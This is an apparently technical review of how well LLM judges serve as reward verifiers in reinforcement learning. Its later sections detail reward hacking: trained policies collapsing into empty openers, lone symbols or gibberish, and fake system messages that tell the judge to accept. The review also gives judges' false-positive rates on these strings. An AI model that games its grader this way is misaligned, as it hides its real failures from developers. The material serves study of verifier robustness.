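People also disagree about labels. For the public test *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), at least two annotators labeled each response independently, and a more experienced one settled disagreements. One yes-or-no question in the harder version is whether an investigation team had sufficient resources, and the reference answer is "no". The response explained that the context doesn't settle the question, and its final answer began with "No" but only repeated that there wasn't enough information to tell. The annotators marked it correct, although under a stricter guideline it could count as a refusal to answer.

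Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected agreement that Su and colleagues computed between two judges, can also compare a judge with people. In the table above, people accept 16.6% of the responses and the judge accepts 20%, so the chance agreement is

0.166 × 0.20 + 0.834 × 0.80 ≈ 0.70

and kappa is (0.95 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.83. The judge that rejects everything gets a kappa of 0. But kappa also depends on how often the policy is right. With the same error rates and a policy that solves 76.1% of the questions, it rises to 0.87. Kappa is therefore suitable for comparing judges on one set of responses, and less so for comparing results from different sets.

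Using a stronger model's verdicts as the gold standard is cheaper than hiring annotators, but the test then measures agreement with that model and counts any error the two models share as correct. For example, if both accept "Thought process:" as a correct answer, the test marks the judge's verdict as correct.

To build VerifyBench, Yan and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B label the responses, and people then corrected its labels. On the finished test, the same model's judgments matched the human labels on only 83.25% of the responses. If the team had kept the model's original labels, roughly one in six would have been wrong, and Llama-3.3-70B would have looked nearly perfect because it would have been graded against its own labels.

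Adding more models to the panel helps less than one would hope. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes. Several models are more useful for finding the responses on which they disagree. People can then check those responses, along with a random sample of the rest to catch errors the models share.

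### The public tests

VerifyBench has 1,000 questions from 41 sources. Each question has one correct and one wrong response, and the responses come from 22 models. A quarter of the questions have numerical answers, and the others have expressions, multiple-choice answers or short texts.

To build VerifyBench-Hard, Yan and colleagues collected about 1.45 million responses from 18 models, had five judges rule on them, and kept those that split the judges three to two. People then labeled a sample of 2,000, half of which proved suitable. Of the final 1,000 responses, 709 are wrong.

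The next table gives a selection of the scores. The last row is a calculation for a judge that always outputs NO.

| Judge | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 95.2% | 86.6% |
| CompassVerifier, 32B | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| xVerify, 8B | 92.0% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 54.7% |
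| Math-Verify (rule-based) | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Always NO | 50.0% | 70.9% |

The top two scores on each test are the highest that Yan and colleagues report. On the hard version, always answering NO would beat Llama-3.3-70B by 16 points, and Math-Verify probably does well because it rejects most doubtful answers. As in VerifierBench, the selection also lowers the scores of the models used to choose the cases, here five judges including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. When five judges split three to two, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy must be between 40% and 60%. They averaged about 61% on the finished test, presumably because some verdicts changed when the team ran the judges again.

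Accuracy also varies by type of answer. GPT-4o was right on 94.8% of the numerical answers in VerifyBench, but on only 87.1% of those with several values and 78.1% of equations. Judges often rejected a correct list because its order differed from the reference. A developer whose questions mostly ask for equations should therefore expect a higher error rate than the average.

Yan and colleagues also reran 12 of the judges without the references. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and all but the smallest model lost between 5.6 and 19 points. This is much stronger evidence for the value of a reference than Zheng and colleagues' 20 trials.

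Li and colleagues published a separate test, also called VerifyBench, that covers several domains. According to Gupta and Joshi, it showed that specialized judges are more accurate than general models but miss valid variants of an answer. VerifierBench, Liu and colleagues' set of disputed responses, draws on 14 datasets. Their 32B CompassVerifier scored 90.8% on it, the highest score they reported.

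### Why random errors slow learning

In the first example, the policy can still learn almost normally even though 21% of the rewards went to wrong responses. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows why, with a derivation that assumes an error depends only on whether the response is correct, not on anything else about its text.

Let a be the false-negative rate, b the false-positive rate and s the share of responses that are correct. A correct response earns an average reward of 1 − a, and a wrong one earns b. The difference is

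(1 − a) − b = J

In a large group, the mean reward is s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b, which simplifies to b + sJ. Subtracting it gives the average advantage of each kind of response, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

correct: (1 − a) − (b + sJ) = J(1 − s)

wrong: b − (b + sJ) = −Js

With a perfect judge, J is 1 and the two values are 1 − s and −s. Random errors multiply both by J. When the policy solves 16.6% of the questions and J is 0.90, a correct response gets an average of +0.75 instead of +0.83, and a wrong one gets −0.15 instead of −0.17, so wrong responses still become less likely on average. The judge rewards 1 in 20 wrong responses, but because its errors are random, no kind of wrong response benefits more than the others.

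GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors also change. In a large group it is

σ = √(m(1 − m)), where m = b + sJ

and the gap between correct and wrong responses becomes J/σ. In the two examples, this leaves 84% of the gap that a perfect judge would produce when the policy solves 16.6% of the questions, and 87% when it solves 76.1%. J is thus an exact scaling factor for Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, and an approximate one for the original formula.

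According to the theory, a policy trained with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps to make the same progress as with a perfect judge. At 0 it learns nothing systematic, and below 0 it learns to give wrong answers. If J is positive and training continues indefinitely, a policy that sometimes solved the question before training reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect judge. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs with randomly corrupted rewards, and accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

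J can also be used for a first comparison between scorers. Gupta and Joshi report error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500. A rule had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, so its J is about 0.90. A language model verifier had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives, so its J is 0.50.

Two judges with the same J can still produce different results. In the experiments by Rad and colleagues, the clean reward led to a score of 20.8. With a J of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The standard deviation of the rewards, σ, may explain part of this difference. If the policy solves 20% of the questions, J/σ is about 0.82 with 60% false negatives and 10% false positives, but 0.63 with the two rates swapped. On hard questions, frequent false positives make the rewards vary more than frequent false negatives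 do, so dividing by σ leaves a smaller difference between the average rewards for correct and incorrect answers.

### Experiments with random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much the arrangement of the errors matters. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, with 16 responses per problem. The reward was the share of three test cases that a program passed, so the true reward was known. In some runs they flipped the results for all 16 responses to a problem, turning passes into failures and failures into passes. In others they flipped the results for individual responses or individual tests.

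| Errors added | J | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0 | 0.900 |
| 10% of groups | 0.8 | 0.891 |
| 20% of groups | 0.6 | 0.893 |
| 30% of groups | 0.4 | 0.880 |
| 40% of groups | 0.2 | 0.817 |
| 50% of groups | 0.0 | 0.599 |
| 10% of responses | 0.8 | 0.864 |
| 10% of test results | 0.8 | 0.854 |

Flipping 10% of the responses did more damage than flipping 30% of the groups, even though J was twice as high with the 10% flips. GLM4 9B, a model from another family, also did worse with individual flips. However, most of the individual-flip settings had only one or two runs, and the team tested every policy on the same 90 problems. The result for flipping 20% of the groups is also imprecise, because the 95% interval for late training includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

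The GRPO formula may explain why individual errors do more harm than group errors. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage, so if 10% of groups are flipped, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the original, and the relative sizes stay the same. If every response in a group fails all the tests, flipping the group makes them all pass, and neither case produces an update. But if each response independently has a 10% chance of being flipped, a group of 16 such failures has an 81% chance of containing at least one false positive, and the policy learns from it.

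A real judge usually errs on individual responses, so the milder results for whole groups probably overstate how much error a policy can tolerate. But real errors aren't fully independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight responses to the same question, though part of that correlation may reflect the question's difficulty.

At a 50% error rate J is 0, yet the trained model scored 0.599, compared with 0.487 for the untrained model. Plesner and colleagues never flipped the penalty for responses without a code block, so the policy could still learn to present its code properly. Some of the gains at other error rates may also come from this.

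Lv and colleagues also flipped rewards for whole questions, this time in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. At 50% it didn't learn, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

The choice of model may account for much of this tolerance. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that results with noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 don't transfer to Llama or OLMo. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct ones. One proposed explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them word for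 word, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) proposes more broadly that models tolerate bad rewards on tasks they are already good at. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-7B tolerated them on mathematics, but neither Qwen nor Llama gained from spurious rewards on difficult logic problems.

Cai and colleagues found larger losses in mathematics, partly because they also measured abilities outside the training task. Gupta and Joshi report that a 3B Llama model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after training with uncorrected errors. Some of these errors depended on the format of the response, and the derivation of J doesn't cover such errors.

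The training setup also matters. El Mansouri and colleagues, also cited by Gupta and Joshi, found that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. They trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a penalty for moving away from the original model and without clipping, which would have limited the size of each update. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. When the number of passes is fixed, slower learning leads to a lower final score, and the penalty makes final accuracy depend on J even in theory.

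Absolute scores are hard to compare across studies. Plesner and colleagues checked 12 of Cai and colleagues' results against the model developers' own reports. In five cases, the developer reported a higher score than Cai and colleagues obtained even after training with clean rewards. Differences in prompts or grading may therefore affect scores as much as errors in the reward do.

### From test accuracy to training results

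In a small experiment, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a mathematics dataset, using a different judge in each run. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of one finding, training made the policy worse when the judge's accuracy was 81% or less and improved it when the accuracy was 92% or more.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | J implied by that accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
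| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.95% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.10% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.00% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.80% | 0.90 |

Yan and colleagues plot the results as curves. They describe the gains with the two stronger judges as significant and say weaker judges "may even degrade the model's capability". The thresholds are the scores of the judges they tested. They used only one small policy and no judge scoring between 81% and 92%, so the experiment can't show what score a judge needs to help the policy rather than harm it.

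VerifyBench has equal numbers of correct and wrong responses, so J, shown in the last column, is twice the accuracy minus one, provided the judge always returns a verdict. All four values are positive, so if the errors had been random, even the weakest judge should have improved the policy, only more slowly. The decline suggests either that the judges were much less accurate on this policy's responses than on the test, or that their errors favored certain kinds of wrong response.

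Plesner and colleagues observed a similar decline when they replaced the test cases with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30B judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4B judge, the policy's score peaked early at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the correct results, but more of the 4B judge's acceptances were wrong. Each judge had only one run and graded a different policy's responses, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

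Among judges that are already good, accuracy predicts much less about how well the trained policy will perform. Gupta and Joshi note that xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify as a classifier, yet training with it improved a policy by only 0.8 points more. An accuracy test is most useful for ruling out bad judges, and a difference of two or three points in accuracy is a weak reason to choose one judge over another.

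Even a judge with a very high score can be exploited if the policy learns to trigger its remaining errors. A judge that wrongly accepts only "Thought process:" scores 100% if none of the 1,000 sampled responses has this form. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't detect reward hacking, and Huang and colleagues saw a policy learn to fool a judge that had done well on ordinary responses. The developer should therefore add empty and evasive responses to the test and report the false-positive rate for each kind separately, because an average over all wrong responses would hide the differences between kinds.

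## How a policy learns to fool its judge

In two published experiments, a policy learned to give responses with no answer in them because its judge accepted them, and its ability to solve problems collapsed. Both judges were given the reference answer, and both had done well on ordinary responses. Later tests found the same weakness in many other judges, including some of the leading models of 2024 and 2025. Researchers only partly understand why this happens.

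### A more accurate judge that failed

The first experiment appears in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, which Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) originally released as *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* and presented at a conference in 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of math problems with short answers, using batches of 1,024 questions with eight responses per question. A cascade of the Math-Verify library and a judge scored the responses.

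One of the judges was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training in judging. Huang and colleagues made another by fine-tuning it, mainly to stop it from overthinking simple comparisons. They took 1,000 questions, had a 32B model write eight responses to each, and had the original model judge every response eight times. They kept the judgments whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's and removed duplicates. This left about 20,000 training examples, each with written reasoning and a verdict.

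The fine-tuned judge was better than its parent by the usual measures. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, its precision was 73%, compared with the parent's 68%, and its recall was 62%, compared with 49%. When each judge graded all answers alone, fine-tuning raised average recall from about 76% to 91%, while precision stayed near 98%.

Huang and colleagues also trained policies on a second mathematics dataset, Skywork-OR1, and on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance. The next table gives the policies' test scores. The mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks, and the last column gives scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

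| Scorer | DeepScaleR, mathematics | Skywork-OR1, mathematics | WebInstruct-Verified, science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy before training | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Rule only | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rule, then parent | 57.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Rule, then fine-tuned judge | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| Rule, then General-Verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward on DeepScaleR surged after about 450 steps. To check whether the policy had improved, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o help grade the new responses. They used these grades to compute an oracle reward, the score a more trusted checker gives the same policy. The two rewards stayed close in the other runs, but in this one the training reward stayed high while the oracle reward fell steeply and accuracy on the benchmarks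 collapsed. The 55.6% in the table comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it understates the damage.

Most of the responses that fooled the judge were either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of random characters. Math-Verify correctly rejected them, but the cascade was designed to pass rejected responses on to the judge.

The same thing happened on the other datasets, after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on WebInstruct-Verified. The failure may have come sooner on WebInstruct-Verified because Math-Verify recognized only 47% of correct answers there, so more of the reward depended on the judge. The policy trained on that dataset ended up slightly worse at science questions than before training.

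GPT-4o is an imperfect oracle because it sometimes accepts empty responses too. It agreed closely with people on 1,000 ordinary examples (kappa 0.93), but that check doesn't cover responses that are only a lone symbol. The true reward may therefore have fallen further than the oracle reward. The drop in benchmark accuracy is separate evidence that the policy got worse.

The two judges were compared using different prompts. The parent's prompt left out the question and included an instruction to reject nonsense, such as a random string. The fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question but had no such instruction. Either difference could have made the parent harder to fool, so fine-tuning may not be the whole explanation. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) reran both judges with these prompts, using policies they had primed to produce empty responses. The policies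 exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the parent in one.

### A collapse into two words

Zhao and colleagues came across the problem while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, another collection from the web, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The policy went through the questions once and wrote four responses to each. They trained it with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, using normalized rewards and a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

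During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. At the same time, the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original model's, rose sharply. The penalty was therefore too weak to prevent the change.

Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:". For another 3%, it wrote only a sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. Similar openers bring the total to more than 99%. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses.

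Such a collapse reinforces itself. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of ordinary responses and 90% of openers. While openers are rare, the average reward is about 0.4, so an opener earns 0.5 more than average and training makes openers more likely. Once openers make up 90% of the responses, the average reward is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. An ordinary response now earns 0.45 less than average, so training makes genuine attempts less likely, even though they still solve 40% of the problems.

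Zhao and colleagues describe one collapsed run, but other researchers have seen the same failure. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that trained policies on MATH with a yes-or-no judge. Five of its ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that became dominant within about 170 steps.

### Thirteen kinds of response without an answer

After the failed run, Huang and colleagues tested 16 judges on 471 DeepScaleR questions, using 13 kinds of response that contain no answer. Lone symbols and gibberish came from the training run, and the team invented the rest. Some of the invented responses assert that the answer is correct, in plain words, in another language or inside formatting code, and some of these add the beginning of an explanation. Others address the judge, for example by imitating a system message that orders it to accept. For each question, the team picked one response of each kind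 at random.

The table gives the false-positive rates for 12 of the judges on four kinds of response, and the average over all 13. All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

| Judge | Lone symbol | Gibberish | Assertion with an empty explanation | Imitation system message | Average of 13 kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.4% | 0.4% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 6.2% |
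| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 5.5% | 77.9% | 41.6% | 23.7% |
| Parent, 1.5B | 23.6% | 20.8% | 25.5% | 1.7% | 12.3% |
| Fine-tuned judge, 1.5B | 29.5% | 10.6% | 27.6% | 32.5% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 9.8% | 61.6% | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.7% | 1.1% | 42.9% | 7.4% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
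| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 5.1% | 37.8% | 32.1% | 12.0% |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | 5.9% | 18.1% | 28.5% | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| xVerify, 0.5B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Fine-tuning raised the parent's average rate by half. The rate for imitation system messages rose from 1.7% to 32.5%, while the rate for gibberish halved to 10.6%, which was still high enough for the policy to learn to use gibberish.

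The Qwen models specialized in mathematics were easier to fool than the general ones at every size shown, even though developers might naturally choose a mathematics model to judge mathematics. Larger models were usually harder to fool, but even Qwen2.5-72B accepted one in ten imitation system messages.

### Ten short strings

Zhao and colleagues used ten even simpler responses: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six opening words or phrases in four languages. The averages in the next table cover all five of their datasets. The general models received the question in their prompt and were asked only for a verdict, while the specialized judges used their own prompts.

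| Judge | Year | Average | Highest rate for one string on one dataset | GSM8K (easy mathematics) | AIME (hard mathematics) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-70B | 2024 | 80.6% | 95.1% | 83.4% | 89.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 2024 | 76.9% | 92.0% | 79.1% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 66.8% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 14.6% | 53.6% | 21.5% | 3.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 2024 | 14.3% | 54.1% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
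| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 12.6% | 31.0% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 4.7% | 28.2% |
| General-Verifier | 2025 | 9.7% | 87.0% | 9.4% | 14.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 2024 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Judge of Su and colleagues | 2025 | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The highest rate matters more for training than the average, because a policy needs only one string that fools the judge. By that measure, General-Verifier is nearly as weak as Qwen2.5-72B.

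Newer models can have the same weakness. In November 2026, Lyu and colleagues reported that Qwen3.6 accepted a lone symbol on 84.7% of problems, although Qwen3.8 accepted almost no empty responses.

Other phrases would still fool the judge if the ten strings were blocked. Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to their three English openers, and tried six of the closest matches on GPT-4o. It accepted them 26.3% of the time on GSM8K, where one phrase worked on half of the questions, and 5.4% of the time on AIME.

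The two tests gave very different results for Qwen2.5-72B, probably mostly because their prompts differed. The model accepted lone symbols 0.4% of the time in Huang and colleagues' test, but accepted punctuation marks 46% to 91% of the time on the three mathematics sets in Zhao and colleagues' test. For untrained judges, Huang and colleagues left the question out of the prompt, allowed reasoning, and included an instruction to reject nonsense. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out, Qwen2.5-72B's rate on mathematics also dropped nearly to zero. A false-positive rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a developer who changes the prompt has to measure it again.

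### Why accuracy doesn't predict resistance

Zhao and colleagues measured an accuracy of 94.3% for Qwen2.5-72B and 89.1% for Qwen2.5-7B on the public test VerifyBench. The larger model also agreed with people more often, but it accepted more than five times as many empty responses. The collapsed policy's responses were nearly all empty, and the larger model judged only about 10% of them correctly.

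Both figures are correct, because accuracy depends on the mix of responses. If one response in 1,000 is empty, a judge that accepts every empty response loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Reinforcement learning then shifts the mix toward whatever the judge accepts, so a weakness that barely affected accuracy at first can eventually determine nearly every reward.

The judge also scores far more responses during training than during any test. If each of the 450 steps in Huang and colleagues' failed run was one batch, the policy had written about 3.7 million responses by the time its reward surged. A kind of response that occurs once in 100,000 would have appeared about 37 times, even if training had never made it more likely. A test of 1,000 responses would almost certainly miss it.

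The false-positive rate on empty responses is a more relevant measure, but it doesn't reliably predict hacking either. The parent accepted 23.6% of lone symbols, yet the policy never exploited this in Huang and colleagues' run. They suggest that the policy was too weak to do so, which is hard to accept because writing a single brace takes no skill and the same kind of policy learned to do it with the other judge. More likely, the policy rarely happened to write such responses, or the parent didn't accept them often enough to reinforce them. General-Verifier likewise accepted 18.1% of gibberish and 28.5% of assertions with an empty explanation, yet Huang and colleagues found no sign of hacking in its runs.

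Resistance to deliberate attacks can be misleading too. Gupta and Joshi cite a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution. It withstood attacks based on its gradients, but a policy still learned to exploit it during training.

### Why empty responses pass

A judge may accept an empty response because its task is to decide whether two answers match, and it has only the reference answer. This would fit the results, since Qwen2.5-72B handles ordinary wrong answers well and fails when the answer is missing. But the judge was also instructed to reject incomplete solutions, and it failed to do so.

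Neither team tested this explanation directly. A direct test would pair each empty response with a version that adds a specific wrong answer, such as "Thought process: 524287" for the subset question. If the missing answer is the cause, the judge should reject the longer version much more often.

In Zhao and colleagues' tests of seven Qwen2.5 models, the false-positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose at 1.5 and 3 billion, dropped at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. On their account, the smallest model only detects that the texts differ, the next two match on loose similarity, and the middle two compare the texts properly. They suspect that the largest two, like Claude 4, sometimes solve the question themselves and check the reference against their own result. False positives drop when the judge isn't shown the question, which partly supports this last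 explanation.

The results for other models don't fit this explanation well. Llama3-8B is about the size of the Qwen models that were rarely fooled, but it accepted 76.9% of the empty responses. A judge that solves the problem itself should also be fooled more often on easy questions, where its own result will match the reference. GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen2.5-72B follow this pattern. Claude, the model that suggested the idea, shows the opposite pattern, accepting 4.7% of empty responses on GSM8K and 28.2% on the much harder AIME questions.

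Some judges, including the parent in Huang and colleagues' test and Qwen3.6 in the 2026 audit, also accept empty responses when they aren't given the question. They can't solve a problem they haven't seen, so solving the problem can't be the only reason judges accept empty responses.

A judge can also fill in a missing answer from the reference. Huang and colleagues give an example in which the correct answer to a sum was 0.3, and the policy answered with only an opening brace. The fine-tuned judge described the brace as "a set containing a single element, which is 0.3", and concluded that this set was equivalent to the number. It had treated the brace as the start of a set and copied the missing number from the reference. The judge had the question too, but it could have made this mistake without it.

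In the gibberish example, by contrast, the judge copied out the random characters, stopped reasoning without comparing anything, and declared the answers equivalent. Fine-tuning was meant to shorten the judge's reasoning, and may have made it stop early more often. These two transcripts show that both mistakes occur, but not how often.

**The training data contained no empty responses.** This explanation has the best experimental support. Zhao and colleagues retrained Su and colleagues' judge with 20,000 added examples of openers labeled NO, which nearly eliminated the remaining false positives. The base model and the original data stayed the same, so the added examples almost certainly caused the improvement. The experiment doesn't prove that the lack of such examples caused the original weakness, because training can correct a fault with another cause.

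Ordinary training data can also make a judge harder to fool. Su and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, which accepted 12.6% of the empty responses, and their training reduced this to 1.1% without any examples designed to prevent hacking. Huang and colleagues' training had the opposite effect. Su and colleagues trained their judge only on verdicts, while Huang and colleagues also trained theirs to reproduce its own reasoning, which may explain the difference. The balance of the labels may also matter. A strong 32B model wrote the responses for Huang and colleagues' training set, so most of them were probably correct, and a judge trained mainly on correct responses tends to accept too much. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

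### Does reasoning make a judge safer?

ByteDance expected detailed reasoning to make its judge harder to exploit. Huang and colleagues instead recommend judges that output a verdict directly. Their main evidence is that xVerify, which is such a judge, accepted almost none of the 13 kinds of response.

A training run on DeepScaleR used the 3B version of xVerify. The training reward and the oracle reward never differed by more than 0.004, while accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7% at step 550. The run showed no sign of collapse, even after passing the point where the fine-tuned judge had failed.

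Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, a judge that reasons before giving a verdict writes a long text that the response can influence, and the verdict then depends on that text, as the transcript about the brace shows. Second, training on verdicts alone mainly teaches the judge to tell correct answers from wrong ones, while training on reasoning also teaches it to imitate many details unrelated to correctness.

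However, xVerify differs from the other judges in its training data and prompt as well as its output. Its training data came from many models and included labels that people had checked, and it is prompted to reject a response whose final answer is unclear. Huang and colleagues did not compare the same judge with and without reasoning, so xVerify's resistance to hacking may come from its training data or prompt.

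Zhao and colleagues' results show that omitting the reasoning isn't enough to protect a judge. They asked Qwen2.5-72B and the two Llama models for only a verdict, and these were the easiest to fool of the judges they tested. Adding reasoning and a majority vote didn't reliably help, and it made Qwen2.5-7B much easier to fool. OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, was fooled less often than GPT-4o (6.0% against 14.6%), but it still accepted one opener on more than a third of the GSM8K questions.

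Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which using judges that reason made exploitation harder to detect but didn't prevent it. The judges graded open-ended tasks, and policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. With reasoning judges, the policies' outputs also fooled the stronger judge that the researchers used as a check, so the results at first seem to favor reasoning.

The two claims conflict less than they seem to because they are based on different kinds of response. ByteDance's test cases were difficult comparisons between two actual answers, where working through the algebra helps. When the response is empty, a judge that reasons can invent the missing answer. Reasoning could therefore help a judge recognize that 2^19 equals 524288 but also make it more likely to accept a lone brace.

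ByteDance's judge might still be an exception, because reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct verdicts, while Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning only trained a judge to imitate reasoning. To test this, researchers would need to train two versions of one judge on the same examples, with prompts that differ only in whether they ask for reasoning, and then use each version to train several policies. Without such a test, a developer has better grounds for choosing a judge by its measured false-positive rate on empty responses than by whether it reasons.

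## Predicting which weakness will be exploited

A judge may accept a dozen kinds of empty response, but a policy usually learns to exploit only one or two. To predict which kind the policy will exploit first, a developer needs to know how often the judge accepts each kind and how often the policy writes it. Lyu and colleagues tested this with real judges in November 2026. Six months earlier, a team at ETH Zurich had studied a simpler case by planting errors in an exact checker.

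### Errors planted in an exact checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so they always knew the models' true accuracy. In each run, they added one kind of error to the checker's results.

The probability of a **random error** depends only on whether the response is correct. For example, the checker might accept each wrong answer with a probability of 20%. The probability of a **systematic error** also depends on the question or the text of the response, as when the checker accepts every response that contains a certain word. Training can teach a policy to write, or stop writing, the text that triggers a systematic error, but random errors have no such pattern to learn.

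The table gives the accuracy of two models after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3, 1.7B | OLMo3, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
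| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three bad outcomes. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly than with a perfect checker but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it stops rising too early, and in a collapse, it falls. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delays, but when the checker rejected half of OLMo3's correct answers, the model was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps.

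Even a checker that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed training. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language detector misidentify the language.

Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the checker accepted answers within a wide margin, it was accepting nearly every wrong response by about step 50. Nearly all rewards were then equal, so they provided little signal for training the policy to be more precise.

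The team also tried accepting wrong answers on only one side of the correct one, which halved the accepted range. This checker made fewer errors at the start, but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo3. A likely reason is that the reward now favored consistent over- or underestimation. The initial false-positive rate predicted the damage poorly. Youden's J has the same problem, because accepting every response that contains "python" hardly lowers J when few responses contain it.

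### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

Both words guaranteed a reward but led to different behavior. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" started its response with the word and then usually solved the problem correctly. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote Python code, which it couldn't run, and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave about −33.05 instead of 79.637.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the **conditional advantage** of a trigger t as

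C(t) = average of A* over the responses that contain t

where A* is the advantage a response would get from a perfect checker. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, so that A* is +1.62 for each correct response and −0.54 for each wrong one. If the trigger appears in one correct and one wrong response, C(t) is (1.62 − 0.54) / 2 = +0.54. If it appears only in wrong responses, C(t) is −0.54.

The outcome also depends on how often the trigger appears before training. Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3 51 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The table shows four of these training runs.

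| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the policy learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | to repeat the prompt without answering |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | to use the phrase while solving the problem |
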